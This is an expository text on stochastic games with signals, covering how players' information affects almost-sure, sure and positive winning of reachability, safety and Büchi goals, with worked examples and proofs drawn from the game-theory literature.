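If the avoider can win almost surely, she can also do so without randomising. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that if a surely winning strategy randomises, she can keep just one of the actions it might choose after each sequence of signals. Every play consistent with the new strategy is also consistent with the old one, so it meets the goal. She can therefore announce the whole strategy before play begins and still win. She also doesn't need signals that record her own actions, because she can work them out from the strategy.

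For positive winning, secrecy can be essential. In Hide-or-Run, the thrower can win positively, but only by randomising. If she fixes the round in which she will throw, the runner can hide until she has thrown and then go home. If she never throws, he can run. So for every pure strategy she might use, the runner has a strategy that leaves her with probability 0 of winning. Carayol and colleagues show that when the avoider must use a pure strategy, no algorithm can decide in general whether she wins positively, even if she sees nothing and the reacher sees everything. Whether she wins almost surely in this setting is still decidable in exponential time.

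She also doesn't need to know which sensors the reacher has, since she can find an almost-surely winning strategy from the starting states, the actions and $q$ alone. So the engineers of the previous section lose nothing by assuming that the environment sees everything, if the controller's only task is to keep the system out of bad states with probability 1.

The complexity results summarised in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) fit this. Whether the opponent sees everything or only part, deciding almost-sure safety is complete for exponential time, which roughly means it is among the hardest problems solvable in that time. But almost-sure reaching and positive safety both get harder when both players see only part.

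### Other goals

The proof uses only one fact about the avoider's goal, that if she loses, she has already lost after some finite number of rounds. The theorem therefore holds for every goal with this property, such as a guard's goal of visiting a checkpoint at least once in every ten rounds, or a controller's goal of never opening two valves at once. In both cases a finite record of play proves failure, and the opponent has a positive probability of reproducing that record from a list.

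The reacher can have such a goal too, for example if he must reach the target within 20 rounds. Any failure is then certain by the end of round 20, so almost-sure and sure winning coincide for him too, and he keeps such a win whatever the avoider learns. In the matching game with a deadline of ten rounds, flipping coins gives him a success probability of $1023/1024$, and no strategy gives him 1. He can win the game almost surely only because he has unlimited time, and he can lose only wins that depend on unlimited time when the avoider learns more.

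The opponent's information doesn't affect sure winning, whatever the goal. This is immediate if sure winning means that every play consistent with the player's strategy meets the goal, because that definition doesn't involve what the opponent sees. Carayol and colleagues instead require that, for every counter-strategy of the opponent, every play consistent with both strategies meets the goal. The two definitions are equivalent, even though an opponent who sees more has more counter-strategies. If some infinite play consistent with the player's strategy fails to meet the goal, even a blind opponent can produce it by following a fixed list of the opponent's actions in that play.

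An infinite list is not enough for almost-sure winning, because an infinite play can have probability zero, as when the coins in the matching game agree forever. With a finite list, the product has only $n$ factors, all positive, so it is positive.

A player can also have one goal to meet surely and another to meet almost surely. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives a method for finding a single strategy that does both when the goals concern which states recur forever. If the opponent learned more, the sure guarantee would still hold, but the almost-sure one might not.

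### If she can be almost safe, she can be safe

In these finite games, an avoider who can guarantee safety with probability arbitrarily close to 1 also has a single strategy that guarantees it with probability 1. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a team of agents who see the state but cannot coordinate their random choices, and the argument also works for a single avoider with signals. By contrast, the runner in Hide-or-Run can guarantee getting home with probability 0.99, 0.999 and so on, using a different strategy each time, but has no single strategy that guarantees it with probability 1.

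Let $\mathcal{T}_m$ be the set of avoider strategies that keep the token off the target with probability at least $1 - 1/m$ against every reacher. These sets shrink as $m$ grows, and by assumption none is empty. The goal is to find one strategy that belongs to all of them.

- Pick a strategy $\tau_m$ from each $\mathcal{T}_m$. A strategy consists of one probability distribution over finitely many actions for each finite sequence of signals. Some subsequence of the $\tau_m$ therefore converges, for every signal sequence at once, to a strategy $\tau^*$. (Mathematicians call this property compactness.)
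- Fix a reacher strategy and a number of rounds $n$. The probability that the token has missed the target so far depends on only finitely many of the avoider's probabilities, and depends on them continuously. If it is at least $1-1/m$ for strategies that converge to $\tau^*$, it is at least $1-1/m$ for $\tau^*$ too.
- The probability of missing the target for $n$ rounds can only fall as $n$ grows, and it tends to the probability of missing it forever. A lower bound that holds for every $n$ therefore also holds for the whole infinite play, so $\tau^*$ belongs to every $\mathcal{T}_m$.

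For every $m$, $\tau^*$ is safe against every reacher with probability at least $1-1/m$, so it is safe against every reacher with probability 1. By the earlier argument, it is then surely safe.

The last step fails for the reacher because his probability of success rises with the number of rounds. A strategy may eventually succeed with probability 0.99 without coming near that in any fixed number of rounds. In Hide-or-Run, the runner's strategies improve as he runs less often, but they converge to hiding forever, and a runner who always hides never gets home if the thrower waits.

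Brice and colleagues have an example with two robots that must get through a guarded door. In each round each robot crosses or hides, while a guard scans one of them. If both cross, they collide and the team has failed. If only the scanned robot crosses, or if both hide, the team can try again. If only the other robot crosses, the team succeeds. Suppose each robot crosses with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, independently of the other. A round then ends in success with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and in a collision with probability $\varepsilon^2$, so the team eventually succeeds with probability

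$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^2} = 1-\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it succeeds 99% of the time and takes 100 rounds on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it succeeds 99.9% of the time and takes 1,000 rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0$, neither robot ever crosses. No strategy succeeds with probability 1, because if both robots might cross in the same round, they might collide, and if only one might cross, the guard scans that one. If the robots could share a coin flip to decide which one crosses, they would win almost surely.

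By the same compactness argument, the avoider always has a strategy that achieves her best guarantee, even when that guarantee is below 1. So if she has no surely safe strategy, her best guarantee is less than 1. Every reachability game has a value, so the reacher can then secure some fixed positive probability of hitting the target.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires the reacher's actions to stay the same. In the door game, the trap has no exit, so the avoider wins surely once the token is in it. Suppose the reacher is given a new action, a key, that takes the token from the trap to the target and has no effect anywhere else. The trap moves from her region to his. So does the start of the game, even if he can't see the token, because he can open either door in the first round and use the key in the second. The key creates a new play, which information alone can't do.

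Some new actions do not matter in this way. Suppose the avoider's opponent could always stand still in some game, and can now also stand still while switching on a silent camera. The token can make the same moves as before, and the avoider receives the same signals. Every play with the camera matches an old one except in his actions and what he sees, so her surely winning strategies remain surely winning.

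The avoider's own signals must also stay the same. Suppose in the room game she sees the room through a sensor, and the reacher redirects its readings to himself. He learns nothing from them, since he already knew the room, but she is now blind. If he flips a fair coin between "stay" and "go" whenever he has the choice, her best plan is to alternate $a$ and $b$. Her chance of survival then halves every second round, and after 20 rounds it is 1 in 1,024. If he had copied the readings and she had still received them, she would still win surely.

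The theorem applies only to safety with probability 1. In the door game, the avoider is safe with probability 1/2 if the reacher can't see the token, and with probability 0 if he can. Even a probability close to 1 can fall to 0. If there are 1,000 equally likely positions, each with its own correct door, she is safe 99.9% of the time against a reacher who can't see the token, but never against one who can. Some plays consistent with her strategy hit the target, and a blind reacher finds one only by luck, while a reacher who sees the token can always pick one.

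With infinitely many positions, an avoider who wins with probability 1 can lose once the reacher learns more. Suppose chance draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the reacher hits the target if he names it exactly. If he can't see the number, he succeeds with probability 0, so the avoider wins almost surely without doing anything. If he can see it, he succeeds every time. Even when he can't see the number, some plays hit the target, so her win is not sure. The proof fails here because each of those plays has probability zero.

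The compactness argument also needs finitely many actions. Suppose the avoider may name any positive whole number $n$, and the token then moves to the target with probability $1/n$ and otherwise to a trap. She can make the probability of reaching the target as small as she likes, but not zero.

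## How states won by the player who must reach the target can be lost

The reacher can win almost surely even if some endless plays miss the target, as long as those plays together have probability zero against every strategy of the avoider. When the avoider learns more, she has more strategies, and one of them may give those plays positive probability. The avoider keeps her almost-sure wins when the reacher learns more, because they hold on every possible play.

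### The room game solved

Suppose the avoider cannot see the room, and the reacher flips a fair coin each round to choose between "stay" and "go". We only need to check the avoider's pure replies, which are just lists of actions because she sees nothing. Let $s(n)$ be the highest probability of surviving $n$ rounds from $u$ that she can get from any list.

Her first action must be $a$. The token is then in $u$ or $v$ with probability 1/2 each, and she has two options for the second round:

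- If she plays $b$, she survives only if the token is in $v$, and it then returns to $u$ for certain. Her best chance over all $n$ rounds is $\tfrac12 s(n-2)$.
- If she plays $a$, she survives only if the token is in $u$, and it is then equally likely to be in either room, exactly as it was after the first round. Her best chance is $\tfrac12 s(n-1)$.

Surviving longer is never easier, so $s(n-2) \ge s(n-1)$ and she should play $b$. With $s(0)=s(1)=1$, this gives

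$$s(n) = \left(\tfrac12\right)^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}.$$

This bound tends to zero, so the reacher wins almost surely. The avoider achieves the bound for every $n$ by alternating $a$ and $b$, and she then makes her mistake in round 4 on average. The reacher also wins almost surely with a biased coin, as long as the probability of "go" is strictly between 0 and 1. The best probability against a clever avoider is about 0.38, which cuts the avoider's chance of surviving 20 rounds from 1 in 1,024 with a fair coin to about 1 in 9,300.

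If the opponent can see the room, she never makes a mistake, so the probability that the other player reaches the target falls from 1 to 0. The moves are the same, and he can still use the same strategy.

Not every sensor keeps her from losing. One that reports the room a round late gives her no new information, because if she survived the last round, she already knows from her own action which room the token was in. One that is right 99 times in 100 only delays her loss. If she trusts it whenever she is unsure, she lasts about 150 rounds on average against the fair coin, but with probability 1 she eventually makes a mistake.

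### Seeing the move before replying

The matching game, also known as repeated matching pennies, is similar. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes it with snowballs. In each round, the reacher throws at the left or right window while the avoider chooses one to stand behind, and he wins once he hits her. As before, he wins almost surely by flipping a fair coin in every round, here to choose the window. She sees the state and every past throw, but this doesn't help her because she would need to know his current throw.

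Each round can be split into two steps, so that he aims first and she then picks a window. If she cannot see his aim, the split changes nothing. If she can, she always stands behind the other window, and he never hits her. Seeing his aim is an information gain in the formal sense, because his aim is part of the state in the split game and her new signal reveals it.

De Alfaro and colleagues explain the role of randomness through information theory. A fair choice between two moves creates one bit of information, and when both players move simultaneously, the opponent can't learn that bit before she moves. A sensor that detects the player's aim gives her the bit in time.

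The order of moves matters here. In the version in *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (Doyen, 2024), the opponent first hides a head or a tail, and the player then guesses which. If he guesses right, he wins; otherwise they play another round. No sensor could help this opponent, because the player flips a coin to decide his guess only after she has made her choice.

### When the avoider can spoil a strategy

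For any finite-memory strategy of the reacher, there is an exact test of whether the avoider can stop it from winning almost surely. Such a strategy $\sigma$ has a finite set $M$ of memory states. Each memory state determines a probability distribution over the reacher's actions, and each new signal determines the next memory state. A *position* is a pair $(k,m)$, where $k$ is the state of the token and $m$ is the reacher's memory state. Once the reacher fixes $\sigma$, only chance and the avoider affect how play moves among the $|K| \cdot |M|$ positions.

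A position is a *refuge* if the avoider, assuming that play is there now, has a strategy based on her later signals that surely keeps the token off the target. She can spoil $\sigma$ if and only if play can get from the start to some refuge with positive probability, without visiting the target on the way. If $\sigma$ uses no memory, a position is just a state.

**A strategy $\sigma$ does not win almost surely if play can reach a refuge before the target.** Suppose some path of $n$ rounds under $\sigma$ leads to a refuge $r$ and misses the target. The avoider plays her actions from that path in order, then ignores her signals so far and follows the strategy that would be safe from $r$. She may never find out whether play reached $r$. But the path has some probability $\varepsilon > 0$, and if play follows it, the token never reaches the target. So $\sigma$ succeeds with probability at most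 $1-\varepsilon$.

In effect, she guesses that she is at $r$. In an example by Gripon and Serre, a player can reach either of two safe states that look alike, and no single plan is safe in both. The player picks the first action at random and then acts as if the token were in one particular safe state, which succeeds with probability 1/4.

**If there is no refuge, the strategy wins.** Let $N$ be the number of non-empty sets of positions, and let $\eta$ be the smallest positive probability of any single step once $\sigma$ is fixed. Let $r$ be any position that play can reach without visiting the target.

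Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the collection of beliefs (sets of positions) from which the avoider can surely stay off the target for $i$ more rounds. The collections can only shrink as $i$ grows, and the same rule produces each one from the one before, so once two consecutive collections are equal, all later ones are equal too. Since there are only $N$ beliefs, this happens by $i=N$. A belief that is safe for $N$ rounds is therefore safe forever.

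Because $r$ is not a refuge, the belief $\{r\}$ is not safe forever, and so it is not safe for $N$ rounds. Whatever pure strategy she follows from there, some play hits the target within $N$ rounds, and that play has probability at least $\eta^N$. Her earlier signals may have told her a great deal, but they only affect which strategy she follows from $r$, and none of them is safe. So in every block of $N$ rounds, her chance of surviving is at most $1-\eta^N$, and

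$$\mathbb{P}(\text{she survives } tN \text{ rounds}) \le (1-\eta^N)^t \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The number $N$ is exponential in the number of positions, and it has to be. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives a short version of this proof that uses the number of states instead of $N$, but that number is too small. A simplified form of another example in the paper shows why. Chance puts the token in the first state of one of four loops, which have 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, and the token moves one step along its loop in each round. The avoider sees nothing and has four actions, one for each loop. If she plays a loop's action when the token is in the last state of that loop, the token moves to the target. In round $t$, she must therefore avoid the action of every loop whose length divides $t$. She has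 a safe action in each of the first 209 rounds but none in round $210 = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7$, although the loops have only 17 states in total.

The second half of the proof needs finite memory. Suppose a reacher can walk to the target whenever he likes, and does so in round $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)^2$ if he has not already gone. However long he has waited, he still has a positive chance of arriving, so there is no refuge, but his total probability of arriving is only 1/2. His memory is infinite because he counts the rounds. The finite-memory requirement doesn't limit the use of the test for finding winning regions, because Bertrand and colleagues proved that a reacher who can win almost surely can do so with finite memory.

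An example in Chatterjee and Doyen's paper with Henzinger shows why the test concerns single positions and not the avoider's real beliefs. Chance moves the token from state 0 to state 1 or 2, which look the same to the player. From state 1 the token can go on to a bad state, while in state 2 it stays forever. The player's belief is never safe, because it always contains state 1, but the token may well be in state 2, and then the player is safe without knowing it.

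### How an information gain creates refuges

When the avoider gains information, play can reach exactly the same positions as before, because her signals do not move the token and she can reach any of these positions by playing a fixed list of actions without looking at her signals. Every old refuge remains a refuge, because she can replay her old strategy. The only possible change is that new positions become refuges, so a strategy that used to win almost surely stops doing so exactly when a reachable position becomes a refuge.

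In the room game, the coin-flipping strategy uses no memory, so the positions are $u$ and $v$. Both are refuges if the avoider can see, but neither is if she cannot. Without sight, even if she knows that the token is in $u$, she has to guess after playing $a$, and even if she knows that it is in $v$, she has to guess two rounds later.

The reacher can stop winning almost surely even if his opponent's sensor switches on late. Suppose the game also counts rounds up to 1,000, and her sensor switches on after that. Against the fair coin, she survives the first 1,000 rounds with probability $2^{-500}$, and from then on she is safe. No other strategy lets him win almost surely either, because if she plays $a$ or $b$ at random until the sensor starts, she survives with probability at least $2^{-1000}$ against anything he does. He can still reach the target with a probability that is indistinguishable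 from 1 in practice.

A starting state leaves the reacher's region only if his opponent can spoil every strategy that wins for him from there. Otherwise he can still win with one she cannot spoil.

### Wins that survive

There are three common cases in which a start stays in the reacher's almost-sure region whatever the avoider learns:

- **He wins surely.** As explained earlier, the opponent's information does not affect sure winning. In terms of the test, no position within reach is a refuge.
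- **He wins almost surely with a pure strategy, in a game without chance and with a known start.** Here his win is in fact sure. Suppose some play consistent with his strategy missed the target. An avoider who saw nothing could play her actions from that play in order. With no coin flips and no random draws, the same play would happen again with probability 1, and he would lose.
- **His strategy already beats an avoider who sees everything.** This is the one-sided game $G_{\text{low}}$ that Chatterjee and Doyen use as a lower bound. Both the snowball game with two windows and Doyen's guessing game are of this kind.

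In the second case, a random start drawn from finitely many states would also work, since each possible start has positive probability and the same list would work from there. But the strategy must be pure and the game must have no chance moves. In the room game, the reacher flips coins, so his strategy is not pure. If chance decided between "stay" and "go" instead, his strategy would be pure because he would have no choices left, but he would still win almost surely against an avoider who cannot see and lose to one who can. The signals must not be random either, because a random signal can serve as a coin.

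### Probability 1 and probability close to 1

De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish almost-sure winning from *limit-sure* winning, where for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the reacher has a strategy that reaches the target with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$. Limit-sure winning is the same as having value 1. Their standard example is Hide-or-Run, which has value 1 even though the runner cannot win almost surely, as shown earlier.

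The test shows why no finite-memory strategy gets him home almost surely. If he ever runs with positive probability, the thrower can wait for that round and throw. She may hit him, and the position after a hit is a refuge because he can never get home from it. If he never runs, his hiding place is a refuge because she can wait forever.

The thrower's earlier strategy, which keeps every strategy of the runner from winning almost surely, changes her probability of throwing from round to round. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) shows that two memory states are enough if she may also randomise what she remembers. For example, she can flip a secret coin at the start. On heads she never throws, and on tails she throws with probability 1/2 in each round until the snowball is gone. If he hides forever, he fails whenever the coin came up heads. If he ever runs, she may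 throw in that round and hit him.

The three grades of winning also differ in how long the reacher needs. De Alfaro and colleagues show that when both players see the state, a reacher who wins surely can do so within as many rounds as there are states. If he wins only almost surely, the average number of rounds is bounded but the actual number is not. If he wins only limit-surely, neither is bounded.

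If the avoider learns more, the reacher can lose his almost-sure win even though the value stays 1. In a variant of Hide-or-Run, a runner who is hit enters the room game in room $u$, where reaching the target also counts as getting home. If the thrower cannot see the rooms, the runner wins almost surely by running with some fixed probability, because even after a hit he goes on to win the room game. If she can see them, $u$ is a refuge, and he loses if he is hit. He can still make the probability of a hit as small as he likes, so the value remains 1, but he can no longer win almost surely.

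Seeing the other player's move before choosing one's own has a larger effect. As described earlier, the runner wins surely if the thrower must decide first and he sees her decision. This makes it a game in which the players take turns and both see everything. *A survey of stochastic omega regular games* notes that in such games sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide if there are no chance moves, and that almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide if there are. If the runner must decide first and the thrower sees his decision, she throws exactly when he runs, so he never gets home and the value falls from 1 to 0.

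### Why no algorithm can recognise value 1

A reacher who plays alone and sees the state wins almost surely whenever he wins limit-surely. If he cannot see the state, the two can differ even without an opponent. Consider a blind reacher with two actions, "wait" and "press", and a token that starts in state $s$:

- Pressing in $s$ sends the token to $g$ or $h$, with probability 1/2 each. Waiting in $s$ does nothing.
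- Waiting in $g$ keeps the token there with probability $x$, and waiting in $h$ keeps it there with probability $1-x$. Otherwise the token returns to $s$. Here $x$ is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1.
- Pressing in $g$ sends the token to the target, and pressing in $h$ sends it to a trap.

Suppose he presses, waits $n$ times, presses again, and keeps repeating this pattern. Each time, the odds of the target against the trap are $x^n$ to $(1-x)^n$. If neither happens, the token was in $s$ and he has started another attempt. In the long run he therefore succeeds with probability

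$$\frac{x^n}{x^n + (1-x)^n}.$$

If $x = 0.6$, he succeeds with probability 98.3% when $n=10$ and 99.97% when $n=20$, although $n=20$ takes about 55,000 attempts on average. The value is 1 for every $x > 1/2$. For every $x \le 1/2$, waiting never improves the odds, and the value is 1/2. He does not win almost surely for any $x$, because his second press always carries some risk of the trap.

Value 1 depends on the exact probabilities, whereas almost-sure winning depends only on which probabilities are positive. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, study blind players of this kind as probabilistic automata, which read a list of letters and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some lists with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They prove that this is true even when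 only one transition in the automaton is random. They also describe a class of automata, called leaktight, for which an algorithm can decide the question.

Leaving out the exact probabilities does not make the problem decidable. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2017) consider automata that specify only which transitions are possible, so each one represents many automata with different probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can distinguish the case where all the represented automata have value 1 from the case where none do, even if it may give any answer when only some do.

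For one player with partial observation, deciding almost-sure winning is EXPTIME-complete whether the goal is to reach a target or to stay safe, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). Deciding limit-sure winning is also EXPTIME-complete when the goal is to stay safe, but it is undecidable when the goal is to reach a target. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, trace the undecidability to information loss that builds up over time without limit. The blind reacher above does better the longer he waits before pressing, so no single waiting time is best.

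Limiting the reacher's memory makes the problem decidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) covers strategies with a fixed number of memory states. In the example with $x=0.6$, a reacher with a single memory state presses with the same probability in every round, so he cannot raise his chance of success above 60%. He needs more and more memory to bring that chance closer to 100%, because he has to count how long he has waited.

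The undecidability of value 1 is also the basis of the earlier result that no algorithm can decide whether an avoider who may not randomise wins positively. Carayol and colleagues proved that result by building a blind player's game into Hide-or-Run. The thrower sees nothing and has to get her randomness from chance moves. In each round she plays a list of actions in the blind player's game, and the result determines whether she waits or throws. To have a positive chance of keeping the runner from home, she must wait with probabilities that approach 1 quickly enough, but always leave some chance of a throw. She can do that only if the blind player's game has value 1, so an algorithm that decided whether she wins positively would also decide value 1.

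## Who can win from each position, and how information changes the answer

From any start, exactly one of three things is true, as Bertrand and colleagues proved:

- the reacher wins almost surely;
- the avoider wins surely;
- both players win positively.

The room game is of the first type if the avoider cannot see the room and of the second type if she can. The door game is of the third type if the reacher cannot see the token.

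No two of these can hold at once. For example, if the reacher has a strategy that wins with probability 1 against every reply, then no strategy of the avoider can win against it with positive probability. It is harder to show that one of them always holds. Suppose the reacher has no almost-surely winning strategy. Then for each of his strategies, the avoider has a reply that wins with positive probability, but she may need a different reply for each one. By the theorem, she has a single strategy that wins with positive probability against all of his. Game theorists call a game with this property determined.

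### How the reacher gets a chance

In every game, unless the avoider wins surely, the reacher wins positively by picking uniformly at random among all his actions in each round and ignoring his signals.

This follows from an elimination procedure that finds the beliefs from which the avoider wins surely. The procedure starts with a list of all her beliefs that contain no target. Each pass removes every belief from which each of her actions could produce a signal that leaves her with a belief not on the list, and the passes continue until no more beliefs can be removed. The remaining beliefs form a collection of the kind described earlier, so she wins surely from them. If a belief is removed in pass $n$, then whatever she does from there, some course of play hits the target within $n$ rounds, and the random reacher follows that course with positive probability.

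In the room game, when she cannot see the room, $\{u,v\}$ is removed first, because each action is a mistake in one of the rooms. Then $\{u\}$ is removed, because $b$ is a mistake and $a$ leads to $\{u,v\}$. Then $\{v\}$ is removed, because $a$ is a mistake and $b$ leads to $\{u\}$, so nothing is left. If she can see the room, $\{u\}$ and $\{v\}$ remain.

There are fewer than $2^{|K|}$ beliefs to cross out. If $\eta$ is the smallest positive probability in the table, and $\delta_{\min}$ the smallest positive probability of a starting state, the random reacher therefore hits the target with probability at least

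$$\delta_{\min}\left(\frac{\eta}{|I|}\right)^{2^{|K|}}.$$

This number is tiny, but it does not depend on the avoider's strategy. Carayol and colleagues similarly prove that if a pure strategy wins with positive probability, it reaches the target within some fixed number of rounds with at least some fixed positive probability. The avoider has no such lower bound, as the Hide-or-Run example showed.

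Random play can be worse than the reacher's best strategy. In the door game, a reacher who knows that the token is in $x$ can open door $a$ and win surely, but random play sends him to the trap half the time.

### How the avoider gets a chance

If the reacher can't win almost surely, the avoider can win with positive probability. Her strategy is more complicated, because she has to guess both where the token is and what the reacher believes.

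Consider first what the reacher must do to win almost surely. He has to keep play away from every refuge, that is, from every position where the avoider could be sure of safety. Since he may not see the token, he keeps track of his *pessimistic belief*, the set of states where it could be if it has not yet visited a target. Bertrand and colleagues collect the beliefs he must avoid in stages. In simplified form, the list of bad beliefs starts empty, and each stage goes as follows:

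- Let the reacher play uniformly at random among the actions that cannot lead him to a belief on the list. Call these the allowed actions.
- Add a belief $L$ to the list if he has no allowed action there.
- Also add $L$ if it contains a state $k$ such that the avoider, starting with the token in $k$ and the reacher's belief at $L$, could surely stay off the target against this random play.

A longer list leaves him fewer allowed actions, which may create new refuges, so the stages continue until the list stops growing. From a belief that is never added to the list, his random play among allowed actions never leads to a listed belief or a refuge, so it wins almost surely by the refuge test in the previous section. Gripon and Serre independently found essentially the same strategy.

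In the door game, the belief {trap} joins the list in the first stage. At $\{x,y\}$, opening either door may leave the reacher with the belief {trap}. He therefore has no allowed action, and $\{x,y\}$ joins the list in the second stage. The belief $\{x\}$ never joins the list, because he can open door $a$.

Suppose the start is on the list. The avoider plays at random at first, and in each round she randomly chooses whether to keep doing so or commit to a guess. A guess consists of a listed belief $L$ and a state $k$ in $L$. Once she commits, she plays as if the token were in $k$ and the reacher believed $L$.

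This guessing strategy has a positive probability of winning against every strategy of the reacher. Suppose his belief is $L$. If he uses only allowed actions from then on, she is safe whenever she has just guessed $L$ and the right $k$. If he may use an action that is not allowed, his belief may become one that joined the list at an earlier stage, and she may make her guess at that moment instead. The argument then starts again from that earlier stage, and it must end because every action was allowed in the first stage. She never learns whether her guess was right, but it only needs to be right with positive probability.

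### The eight cases

The theorem pairs the four winning regions. A start is in the reacher's positive region exactly when it is outside the avoider's almost-sure region, and in her positive region exactly when it is outside his almost-sure region. This settles what better information does to all four:

| Winning region | Reacher learns more | Avoider learns more |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, almost surely | can grow | can shrink |
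| Reacher, positively | unchanged | can shrink |
| Avoider, almost surely | unchanged | can grow |
| Avoider, positively | can shrink | can grow |

When the reacher learns more, the avoider's almost-sure region stays the same, as shown earlier, and so does the reacher's positive region, which is everything outside it. Random play gives a second proof, because it doesn't use his signals and so better signals cannot improve on it. His almost-sure region can grow but cannot shrink, because he can replay his old strategies. Her positive region loses exactly the starts that his almost-sure region gains. In the door game, giving him sight moves the start from her positive region to his almost-sure region. The two middle entries do not change, because he already had a chance of winning from that start and she was never certain to win.

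If the avoider learns more, she can still use her old strategies, so her two regions can only grow and his two can only shrink. The room game shows all four changes at $u$, where she has no chance without sight and wins surely with it.

In terms of the three types of start, a sensor for the reacher can do only one thing, which is to turn a start where both players have a chance into one that he wins almost surely. It can never give him a chance where he had none. A sensor for the avoider can make three changes:

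- **From a certain loss to a certain win**, as in the room game.
- **From a certain loss to a chance**, as in the room game with a sensor that switches on after 1,000 rounds.
- **From a chance to a certain win.** Swap the roles in the door game, so that the avoider must pick the right door or the token goes to the target. She survives with probability 1/2 if she cannot see the token and with probability 1 if she can.

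An announcement that both players hear has the same effect as informing the reacher and then the avoider. It therefore never takes a sure win from the avoider or gives the reacher a chance where he had none. If both players had a chance before, the announcement can help either of them. In the door game, announcing the coin's result makes the starting position a win for the reacher, or for the avoider in the version with swapped roles.

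### Where the three types are not enough

The theorem fails if players can use only pure strategies. In the matching game, the reacher needs the two players' actions to differ, and Carayol and colleagues point out that each player has a reply that defeats any given pure strategy of the other. So neither player has a pure strategy that wins with positive probability against every reply, and the starting position belongs to none of the three types.

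The table also changes, because the reacher's positive region can now grow when he learns more. For example, if the avoider has to choose first in each round and he sees her choice, he wins the matching game immediately with a pure strategy. The avoider's almost-sure region stays the same, because she never needs to randomise to be certain of safety.

The theorem can also fail when a player has several goals at once. In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) study games in which the players take turns and see everything, and a player's aim combines conditions such as "reach $A$ with probability 1" and "stay inside $B$ with positive probability". They prove that the game is determined if the conditions are joined only by "and" or only by "or", if they all require probability 1, or if they all require positive probability.

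Some combinations of goals are simple to handle. If a player has a different strategy for achieving each of three goals with positive probability, he can pick one of the three uniformly at random at the start. Each goal then has at least a third of the probability that its own strategy gives it. A player who must reach several sets with probability 1 can treat them as a single target, which consists of the states that belong to at least one of the sets and from which he can almost surely reach all the others.

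Aims that combine both kinds of condition using both "and" and "or" need not be determined. For example, suppose a coin is tossed in view of both players. On heads, player 1 opens the left or right door of one pair, and on tails, player 2 opens the left or right door of another. Player 1 wins if the two left doors both have a positive probability of being opened or both have probability 0. Each player's strategy determines whether one of the left doors has a positive probability, so player 1 wants these choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Neither has a strategy that wins against every reply. Randomising does not help, because a player who opens the left door even one time in a thousand has given it a positive probability.

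Graf and colleagues show that deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete in the determined cases, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is harder for mixed aims, and they leave open whether any algorithm can solve it in general. If no condition requires safety with positive probability, an algorithm exists, and the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time.

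### Visiting the target again and again

A reacher may want to visit $T$ repeatedly. For example, a controller may have to return to a charging station for as long as it runs. Visiting $T$ infinitely often is called a *Büchi* goal, after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, and the opponent's goal of keeping the number of visits finite is called a *co-Büchi* goal.

For almost-sure winning, Chatterjee and Doyen recall a simple way to turn a Büchi goal into ordinary reaching. Add a new state $g$ with no exit. Whenever the token visits $T$, let it move to $g$ with some fixed probability, say 1/2, and otherwise continue as before. The reacher's new task is to reach $g$. If $V$ is the number of visits to $T$ in the original game, and $\mathbb{P}'$ denotes probabilities in the new one, then

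$$\mathbb{P}'^{\,\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}(\text{never reach } g) = \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\tau}_{\delta}\big[2^{-V}\big], \qquad \text{where } 2^{-\infty}=0.$$

The right side is 0 exactly when $V$ is infinite with probability 1. So a strategy wins the Büchi game almost surely exactly when it wins the new reaching game almost surely.

Two earlier results carry over to Büchi goals, where the reacher tries to visit $T$ infinitely often. Either the reacher can do this almost surely, or the avoider has a positively winning strategy for keeping the number of visits finite. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* also states this result. The set of positions from which the reacher wins almost surely can grow when he learns more and shrink when the avoider does.

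The other half of the theorem fails, because the avoider does not always win almost surely when the reacher has no positively winning strategy. In the following game, the reacher has no positively winning strategy and the avoider has no almost-surely winning strategy. The token starts in $r$, which the reacher wants it to visit infinitely often. In each round the avoider, who sees everything, may leave the token in $r$ or move it to $w$. The reacher sees nothing and may wait or press a button. Pressing returns the token from $w$ to $r$, but if the token is in $r$ when he presses, it falls into a trap.

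- **The avoider does not win almost surely.** If there is any chance that she keeps the token in $r$ forever while he waits, he can simply wait. Otherwise he can wait until she has moved it with probability 0.99, press, wait until she has moved it again with probability 0.999, press, and so on. He then brings the token back every time with probability of about 0.989.
- **The reacher does not win positively.** Against any fixed strategy of his, she can work out how likely he is to press in each coming round. Each time the token is in $r$, she leaves it there until the probability that he presses for the first time after she moves is below 1/2. He gets the token back with probability below 1/2 each time, so with probability 1 he gets it back only finitely often.

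She can still win with probability as close to 1 as she likes. For example, each time the token arrives in $r$, she can keep it there forever with probability 0.01 and otherwise move it at once. If he keeps pressing, he eventually falls into the trap. If he stops at some point, he wins with probability at most 0.01.

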